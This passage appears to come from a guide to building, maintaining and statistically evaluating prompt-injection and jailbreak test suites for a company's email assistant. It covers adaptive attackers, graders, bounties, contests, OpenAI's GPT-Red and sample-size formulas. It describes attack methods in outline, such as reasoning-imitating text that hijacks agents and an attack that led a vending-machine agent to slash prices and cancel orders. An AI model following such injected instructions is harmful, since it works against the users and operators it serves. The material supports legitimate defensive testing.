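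Stored attacks can find weaknesses that adaptive ones miss. CART measured, among other risks, whether a model would use tools beyond its authority. The stored prompts exposed at least a little of this risk in all seven target models, while the adaptive tests exposed none in four of them. CART may have run few such tests on those four because it had found easier weaknesses elsewhere. An adaptive attacker pursues whatever is working, so a company that wants every rule tested each time needs a list of attacks that covers them all.

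### How to maintain the suite

The company could begin by dividing its 400 emails into three parts: 100 anchors that never change, a private set of 100 that developers don't see, and a working set of 200 that developers can read and learn from. The proportions are a matter of judgement, but each part should cover all the goals, so that differences in score between parts don't just reflect differences in subject.

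Somebody outside the development team should hold the private set and report only the success rate for each category. Nobody should use the set to train the model, write filter rules or choose examples for the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues, discussing the use of their findings as training data, warn that without separate training and test sets, developers may mistake memorisation for better defence. If developers have to read a successful private attack to make a repair, that attack should move to the working set and a new one should replace it. The company should also check that its model provider won't train on the emails it sends.

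Keeping the tests secret may not be enough, however. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests that a model familiar with the general format of security tests may do better on them without having seen any particular item. This is a hypothesis, but varying the form of the private attacks takes little effort. To look for signs that its assistant has learned surface features, the company can also send it harmless emails that imitate the style of stored attacks. If the assistant rejects those too, its good score may come more from recognizing the style than from detecting the hidden instructions.

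Anchors make it possible to compare versions over several years. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes how PASCAL VOC, an annual image-recognition contest, kept its categories and rules steady from 2005 to 2012 while developing its tasks, so researchers could follow progress from year to year. Scores eventually bunched near the top there too. When scores on the company's anchors reach zero, it should choose new anchors and run both sets on at least one version before dropping the old set from its reports. Otherwise it won't know how scores on the two sets correspond.

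The working set needs a written rule for retiring attacks, because the people whose system is being tested will otherwise be tempted to remove the ones that make it look bad. For example, the company could retire an attack after it has failed against four successive versions and replace it with a recent one that has the same goal. The company should keep retired attacks in an archive, along with attacks on flaws the developers have since repaired, because those weaknesses may return. It can run the archive at each release without counting the results in the main success rate. It can safely delete an attack only if the function it targeted no longer exists.

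Replacements can come from adaptive tests, reports of real attacks and public contests. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests which ones will last. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The company should therefore develop replacements against the most resistant model it can get, even if its assistant uses another. When a new tool gives attackers new goals, the company also needs attacks that pursue them. It should report those results separately at first, because adding them to the total would change the success rate even if the assistant stayed the same.

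The suite also includes the grader, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent a model the same undisguised harmful requests. The measured success rate was 100% when the grader looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model assessed the content of the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. NIST likewise found that the average success rate on five goals rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

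The company should give each grader a version number and record its instructions, success threshold and number of attempts per attack. It should also keep the assistant's responses and tool calls so that, when it changes the grader, it can apply the new one to the old records and see how much of the difference comes from grading. For the email assistant, much of the grading can be a simple check of whether the assistant called the sending tool with the wrong recipient or content. That is safer than asking a model, since an adaptive attacker may find ways to score well with the grader without achieving the goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this when their attacker raised its score against StruQ just by repeating a phrase, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

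A low attack success rate may also mean that the assistant has stopped being useful. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. The suite should therefore include genuine emails, such as invoices, and the company should report how many the assistant handles correctly.

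### A check for staleness

To find out whether a suite has worn out, the company can compare it with an adaptive attacker on the same goals. Let *F* be the share of goals that at least one stored attack achieves, and *A* the share that an adaptive attacker achieves within a fixed budget. Both must face the same version of the assistant and the same grader. The gap is

$$S = A - F$$

Even a new suite will usually have a lower attack success rate than an adaptive attacker, who gets more tries and can learn from them. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, this gap was 70 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defence, 65 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 for Meta SecAlign after its special training. The important measure is therefore how much the gap has grown since the suite was new.

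This example of the company's check uses invented numbers. At launch, the 400 emails achieved four of the 20 goals, so *F* was 20%. An adaptive attacker with a limit of 200 queries per goal achieved seven, so *A* was 35% and the gap was 15 points. A year later, the stored emails achieved none of the goals, and an equally capable attacker with the same limit achieved eight. *F* was then 0%, *A* was 40% and the gap was 40 points. The assistant was about as easy to break as it had been at launch, because the difference between seven goals and eight is too small to mean anything, but someone who saw only the fixed suite's results might have concluded that the developers had solved the problem.

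The two rates are more informative together than the gap alone:

| Stored attacks | Adaptive attacks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed less | Succeed less | The assistant has become more resistant |
| Succeed less | Succeed about as often | The suite is stale, because the fixes fit its wording |
| Succeed about as often | Succeed more | Attackers have improved, or the assistant has a new weakness that the suite doesn't cover |
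| Succeed more | Succeed more | The assistant has lost resistance |

If adaptive attacks succeed more often, the company can rerun the attacker it used at launch to see whether the assistant or the attacker has changed. When both rates are low, it should check that the adaptive attacker can find a known weakness. It should also record how many queries each success took. Meta SecAlign's training barely changed the search's success rate but made the search take longer, which would discourage some attackers.

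The company should decide in advance how large an increase calls for new attacks, perhaps 20 points. It would be a mistake to refresh the suite by adding the eight winning emails and then measure the gap on the same goals. *F* would rise to 40% and the gap would vanish, but only because the suite now included the emails that had already worked on those goals. The company can avoid this as CAISI did, by developing the new attacks on some tasks and trying them on others. If they also succeed on tasks that their writers never used, the suite can again find weaknesses that weren't already known.

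## Choosing between automated and human attackers

The company now needs new attacks, which it can get by running an automated search, asking its own security staff, hiring outside specialists, or inviting strangers to compete for prizes and bounties. The choice affects which flaws a retest can find and how much it costs.

| Source | What it tends to find | Cost | Speed | Access needed | Repeatability |
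|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Many versions of a technique, including odd text that people wouldn't think of | Model fees, and staff to set it up and check results | Minutes to days | Many queries and an automatic way to score them | Good with the same attacking model and settings, though single runs vary |
| In-house experts | Flaws that depend on how the company built its system | Salaries | Can start at once | Usually everything | Fair, but the same people run out of ideas |
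| Hired outside experts | Techniques that worked on other organisations' systems | Hourly or daily fees | Days of testing, after time to agree a contract | A test copy and a confidentiality agreement | Fair, with similar skills and the same hours |
| Contests and bounties | The widest range of ideas, and many near-duplicates | Prizes, a platform and judges | Weeks to months | A copy that strangers can safely attack | Poor, because the crowd changes |

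Published prices for human attackers vary a lot. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns untrusted text into images, researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company. They worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model, so each success cost about $52. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the late-2025 contest from which NIST drew its advice on choosing replacement attacks. The contest had $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which works out to less than $5 in prize money per success.

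Neither figure measures the cost of finding a new kind of attack, which is what the company wants to know. The contest's low figure covers only prize money and leaves out the cost of running the contest and the time of people who won nothing. The targets also differed, and many successful attacks in a contest are variations on each other.

Automated attackers are much faster than human ones. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models attacked the same ordinary software. Each model typically needed about 30 seconds for its first successful exploit. Gemini Flash-Lite took full control in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini used 98 different routes in 100 runs. A company comparing two versions of its assistant would prefer an attacker as consistent as Gemini Flash-Lite. GPT-4o-mini might be better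 for finding unknown weaknesses because it varies its attacks so much.

A commercial model may also refuse to write attacks, in which case the company would need an open model that doesn't, as Franco did.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two AI systems released six months apart. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. The first system took ten minutes, because a publicly known technique still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well.

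Both systems fail a pass mark such as "no expert finds a universal jailbreak", as does every other system AISI has tested. The time to first success shows how much the defences improved and gives some indication of who can get through them. At $139 an hour, ten minutes of expert work costs about $23 and seven hours about $970. An organised group could easily afford either, but someone acting on impulse is more likely to give up during seven hours than during ten minutes.

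The comparison covers only two systems and one type of misuse, which companies defend against unusually well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single search also depends on luck, since an expert may happen to try the right idea first.

The testers were highly skilled, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. But time to first success measures how long it takes to find an attack, and a novice can copy a published jailbreak in minutes. If an expert needs seven hours to break a system in January and somebody posts the technique online in February, breaking the same system in March could take ten minutes. Time to first success is useful for retesting because it can fall even when the system stays the same.

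The company could give three testers the same goals and up to eight hours each, then record how long each takes to succeed. If nobody succeeds, it should record "more than eight hours" instead of a pass. It should also note which automated tools the testers used, because a better tool would shorten the time without any change in the assistant.

### What public contests have found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, where the agents had tools to use and rules to follow. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded (roughly 3.4%). The participants shared $171,800 in prizes. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario.

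Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, counted by user session. The higher rate for indirect injections is a concern for the email assistant, since anyone can send it an email.

The organisers also took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the others. As in the late-2025 contest, attacks on resistant models transferred well to weaker ones. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours in three Gemini models and on 33% in two models from other developers. When the company moves to a newer model from the same provider, it should therefore start by testing the attacks that broke the old one. Those attacks may also work on a model from another provider, so the company should keep them if it switches.

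In the late-2025 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. Discoveries in software bounties usually slow down, but this contest counted successful attacks, not separate flaws. The steady rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses, because those who had found one good technique could keep producing variations of it.

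Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. Its first contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2. The rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban.

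Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. When Gray Swan's platform opened in 2024, most targets were chatbots, and its best attacker was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking them. Attacking an agent takes more technical work, such as setting up a test environment and planting text on a website where the agent will read it. The platform's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, though Fredrikson said keeping them interested took a lot of effort. The new version of the platform has challenges for beginners and training certificates.

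A company that runs its own public contest to test an email assistant may not attract many good attackers, even with generous prizes. It could instead pay for a private contest on an existing platform, where vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. Either way, it needs a copy of the assistant with invented emails. Success rates from different contests aren't comparable, because the participants, scenarios and prizes will all have changed.

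### Putting a price on a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The researchers collected 67 building blocks, such as ways of framing a request or encoding text, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

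Testing every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages for each model and each of five subjects:

1. Try the attack on eight requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and again continue if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on the full set of 72, and count it as universal if it works on at least 75%.

The results, from July 2026, were very uneven:

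| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The expert was far more efficient. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But both sets worked best against the same models in the same subjects. For the two weaker models, the two sets' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already found. This fits the data, but the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the program, so had little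 chance of finding a different kind of weakness.

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that they measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which can work better against well-defended models, so an attacker who learns from each refusal might succeed after spending less than $14,000. In a check, the automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified, so the team may have undercounted jailbreaks.

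The method's main advantage for retesting is that a team can run the same attacks again. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none. Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four subjects, and more overall under random search. A single price for each version would have hidden the improvement in biology, so a company that copies the method should report a price for each type of goal. It should also record the number of queries, because a cut in model fees would lower the price of a jailbreak even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

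### Bounties for safeguards and for software

AI companies run two kinds of bounty that outsiders easily confuse. A safeguard bounty pays people for getting a model to do something it should refuse. A software bounty pays them for finding ordinary security flaws, such as a fault in a website that lets one customer read another's conversations. A company can repair that fault and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

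Anthropic published unusually detailed results from two tests of its safeguards against questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In the first, it offered participants up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak for a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened a public demonstration in February 2025. There, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours over about a week. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

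The second test shows that 3,000 hours without success on one version is a poor guide to the safeguards of the next. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because it had a different system, more people and different questions. The payment works out at about $15 for each hour participants spent, far below the $139 for hired experts, because most people who enter a contest earn nothing.

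OpenAI has also run safeguard bounties. Its biological bounties have required participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and it doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for how many people tried, for how long and with what success. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because few people tried to break it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI would pay a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical software flaw, plus bonuses. OpenAI introduced larger bonuses for loyal researchers and separate pools of money for testing newly launched features. A safeguard bounty could also pay extra after a launch, when testers can expect to find the most.

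People who find a jailbreak outside these programmes may have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave has first-hand experience of the problem, but also a stake in it, because he runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports jailbreaks. A company that wants outsiders to report jailbreaks for free should at least publish a contact address and promise not to take legal action over good-faith research.

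### Whether people still find what machines miss

Until recently, people seemed clearly better at inventing attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. But *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking but effective inputs that programs find when they can use a model's internals. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 214,271 attempts to solve 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, only 5.2% of the users automated anything, and they may already have been more skilled.

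In the October 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers as a group succeeded in 100% of scenarios, and automated attackers succeeded in 69%. The best evidence for automated attackers came nine months later in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It could try an attack, see the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when the attack worked, and rewarded the defender when it resisted and still finished its task. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

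OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the late-2025 contest, which it had not used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

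The gap between 84% and 13% probably exaggerates the difference between automated and human attackers. Wallace and colleagues say they removed each human-written attack from its scenario and had a model write a new one, and they report average success rates. The 13% therefore seems to be how often a typical human attack worked, and the share of scenarios that at least one of the contest's 464 participants could break may be much higher. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can show which attack is better, and comparing one persistent automated attacker with an average over many people needs that kind of scrutiny.

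Even without special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did considerably better when it could query the target and revise. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, but other companies can build a similar loop around a model they rent or download. GPT-Red is also based on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so a newer automated attacker would probably do better still in the same comparison.

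AISI's automated method for breaking the best-defended systems is further evidence in favor of automated attackers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that the method evaded classifiers (a kind of filter) that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. But human researchers invented the method that the program carried out.

This division of labour is the best remaining argument for human attackers. In the GPT-Red tests, people had already chosen the scenario, the goal and where the attack would go. Somebody attacking the company's assistant might first notice that suppliers can upload files to the document store, and then think about what to write in one. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. They also gave it less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks for harmful content.

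GPT-Red's most striking discovery also had a precedent. An early version found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could make the model treat an attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Contestants had used much the same trick in the spring of 2025, and the organisers listed it among the most common strategies, although OpenAI considered it new when GPT-Red found it. GPT-Red may well have found it independently and developed it further, but a company that had studied the contest would have known to test for it.

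On balance, automated attackers should now do most of the work once somebody has defined a goal and a way in. People are more useful for checking whether an apparent success is real and for finding new goals and ways in. The evidence that people are better at finding them is weak, because neither OpenAI nor FAR.AI compared people with automated attackers at looking for new scenarios. A company whose automated attackers can explore its whole system should let them look for new scenarios too.

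The company should also avoid judging a model with the attacker that helped train it. A different attacker, human or automated, would give a more independent result. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and when GPT-Red tried direct prompt injections on GPT-5.6 Sol, only about one in 2,000 worked. OpenAI also tested other attacks, and every stored human attack from the contest failed after it discounted one grading error. But those attacks were months old, and their writers had no chance to adapt to the new model.

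### How to get new kinds of attack

A retest with four human testers could use two from the previous round and two newcomers. The veterans know what worked last time and can tell whether the assistant has become harder to break. The newcomers could try their own ideas on the first day and read the archive of earlier attacks on the second. In the next round, the company would replace the two veterans. Google's experience after its pay rise also supports having both groups.

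The newcomers needn't all be security specialists. The Melbourne lawyer is one example. An accountant would know what a plausible request to change payment details looks like, and a fluent speaker of another language might notice that the filters work poorly in that language. Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The company should still include someone with a strong record, because Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

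Automated attackers need variety too. Early attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow range of strategies. Training against many defenders with different strengths made them look for each one's weakness. A company that can't train its own attacker can still change the attacking model between rounds, after first running the old one for comparison. GPT-Red also responded well to examples and general advice about strategy, which suggests a way to combine human and automated attackers. A person could come up with an idea for an attack, and a model could develop hundreds of versions of it overnight.

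Testers should know which defences the assistant has and how they work. Otherwise they may spend most of their paid hours discovering that a filter exists, which a patient criminal would have time to find out. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, knowing how MELON worked also helped the automated search. If the company wants to know how much secrecy slows attackers, it can leave one tester uninformed and compare that tester's time to first success with the others'.

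The instructions also affect what testers look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises partly by whether testers could attack anything or had to pursue particular harms, and whether they worked alone or in teams. The company could assign specific goals for most of each round, so that it can compare rounds, and leave the last day for testers to try anything they think it has overlooked.

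Payment should favour new techniques. The 2025 contest rewarded the first success against a target but also the total number of successes, which gave people a reason to submit many variations of one good attack. The company could instead pay, for example, $3,000 for the first attack that uses a new technique, gets into the system in a new way or causes a new kind of harm, and $300 for a variation that gets past an existing repair, because it shows that the repair was too narrow. It would pay nothing for a mere rewording of a known attack it hasn't fixed yet. Someone outside the development team should decide which findings are new, using a list of known techniques that testers can read before they start.

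## Deciding how many attempts a retest needs

Suppose the company's testers make 300 attempts to hijack the email assistant and all of them fail. The measured success rate is zero, but the assistant may still be vulnerable. Even if one attempt in 500 worked on average, 300 failures in a row would be more likely than not.

### What a clean result rules out

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that a clean result leaves plausible, testers can set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

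$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts with no successes, the rule puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, the testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

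The 300 attempts may also provide less information than 300 independent ones would. If the testers wrote 12 emails and made 25 variations of each, an assistant that resists one variation will probably resist most other variations of the same email. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a correction from survey research, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but it is better than treating every variation as a separate test.

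Testers should also state whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur describes a 2023 test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the share of responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful.

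The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In June, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on the success rate. Willison still advised against using such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

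### Attackers who keep trying

A low success rate per attempt is little protection if the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if 300 test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, which would give the same attacker a 39% chance.

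The formula exaggerates the effect of persistence when some goals are much harder than others. Suppose attempts at one of the company's 20 goals succeed 40% of the time and the other 19 goals are impossible. The average is again 2% per attempt, but 50 attempts at every goal would achieve only one of the 20, or 5%.

Real systems fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra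 safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200.

Testers can estimate the effect of many attempts from a smaller number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one. If *A*ₙ is the share of requests that succeed within *n* attempts, the share for a larger number *N* is approximately

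$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* is small when many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts add little. Between ten and 100 attempts, the share of attacks that Opus 4.5 withstood fell from 66.4% to 37%, which gives an *α* of about 0.25. At that rate, about 79% of attacks would succeed within 1,000 attempts, though this is a rough illustration based on two points. Feng and colleagues estimate *α* from the number of successes on each request. They used results from 100 attempts to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 percentage points.

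In the same study, one attack was less effective than another on a single attempt but more effective by the fifteenth. The company should therefore choose a number of attempts per goal that a real attacker might make, use that number in every round, and also report the success rate for a single attempt.

### Detecting a change between versions

It usually takes more attempts to show that an update has weakened the assistant than to show that the assistant is vulnerable. Suppose attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against the old version, about the rate for Fable 5 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the company wants to notice a rise to 5%. It is willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The number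 of attempts needed on each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.027 and 0.05, the answer is about 1,100 attempts per version. The company's 400 emails would detect such a rise only about 40% of the time. They would be enough for a rise to 8.2%, as large as the one Franco found after the minor update, which needs only about 260 attempts per version. Small changes at low rates are much harder to detect. To notice that the rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs 4,670 attempts per version.

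Anthropic used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure when it compared defences for models that browse the web. Improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. With the same safeguards, the rate against Opus 4.5 was 1.4%, and chance could explain the difference between the two models even with that many attempts. Anthropic's attacker also adapted over as many as 100 attempts in each environment, so the attempts were not independent and the uncertainty is larger than if they had been.

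The company often needs fewer attempts if it sends the same attacks, aimed at the same goals, to both versions. An attack that succeeds against both, or fails against both, provides no evidence of a change, so McNemar's test uses only the attacks that succeed against one version and fail against the other. Suppose 11 of the 400 emails succeed only against the new version and two succeed only against the old one. If the update made no difference, each of those 13 would be equally likely to succeed against either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

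The more the successes against the two versions overlap, the fewer attacks a paired test needs. If success against one version is unrelated to success against the other, pairing doesn't reduce the number. Suppose 2.2% of attacks succeed against both versions, 2.8% only against the new one and 0.5% only against the old one. The overall success rates are still 2.7% for the old version and 5% for the new one, but about 490 attacks are now enough.

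Runs of an adaptive attacker are harder to pair, because the attacker takes a different path each time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* concludes that reporting a single run is not enough. The company should run its automated attacker from the start several times against each version and compare the spread of results.

### Common failures and rare ones

A fixed suite can provide good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. Kaur measures this with what the paper calls an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is risky, given how many tests the operator can afford. For a clean result, Kaur compares a risky system, against which attempts succeed at rate *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, against which they succeed at a lower rate *p*ₛ. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system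 is the risky one by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Suppose a system is risky if 1% of attacks succeed and acceptable if 0.5% do. If no attack succeeds in a run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the odds that the system is risky are multiplied by about 0.07. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77. A company that began with even odds would still face a 44% chance that the system was risky.

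Kaur calculates how many independent attempts an operator would need at different rates if every attempt failed. In the last two rows, the acceptable system has half the rate of the risky one.

| What the operator wants | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance that a system with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A tenfold shift in the odds towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
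| A hundredfold shift | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The shift in odds an operator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a risky system would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, an operator that starts with even odds needs a hundredfold shift. Getting that shift from testing is practical at a failure rate of 1% but not at 0.001%, where Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. Nobody knows the true rates of most catastrophic failures, so Kaur doesn't say which of them are too rare for a test set to rule out.

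Kaur also points out that when attacks on the risky system succeed 1% of the time, a clean run of 520 attempts is stronger evidence than a run with one successful attack. The risky system would be expected to produce about five successes, so seeing only one also favours the acceptable system. But a single success that testers can reproduce proves that the attack is possible, which no number of failures can rule out.

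A trial by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a stored prompt, as long as testers count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is risky ninefold. If the success rate that counts as risky for stored prompts is 0.1%, about 4,400 of them would have to fail to lower the odds as much.

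If a campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of system, the odds that a tested system is one kind rather than the other stay the same whether the campaign succeeds or fails. For the same reason, how long AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak is more informative than whether they find one.

The company should therefore check its test on a version of the assistant it considers acceptable, as well as on a copy with the filters switched off, because a test that breaks every version would also succeed on the unfiltered copy. However, the company can't be certain that any version is acceptable.

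### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the company checks ten categories of attack every month and raises an alarm whenever a change is significant at the 5% level. Over a year it makes 120 comparisons. Even if the assistant never changes, about six will produce false alarms, and 40% of months will have at least one. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may start to ignore the alarms.

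One remedy is Holm's correction. For each category, the company calculates a p-value, the probability that, if nothing had changed, the difference would be at least as large as the one it saw. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5%, but it requires more attempts. Detecting the rise from 2.7% to 5% takes about 1,860 attempts per version in each category at a threshold of 0.5%, instead of 1,100 at 5%.

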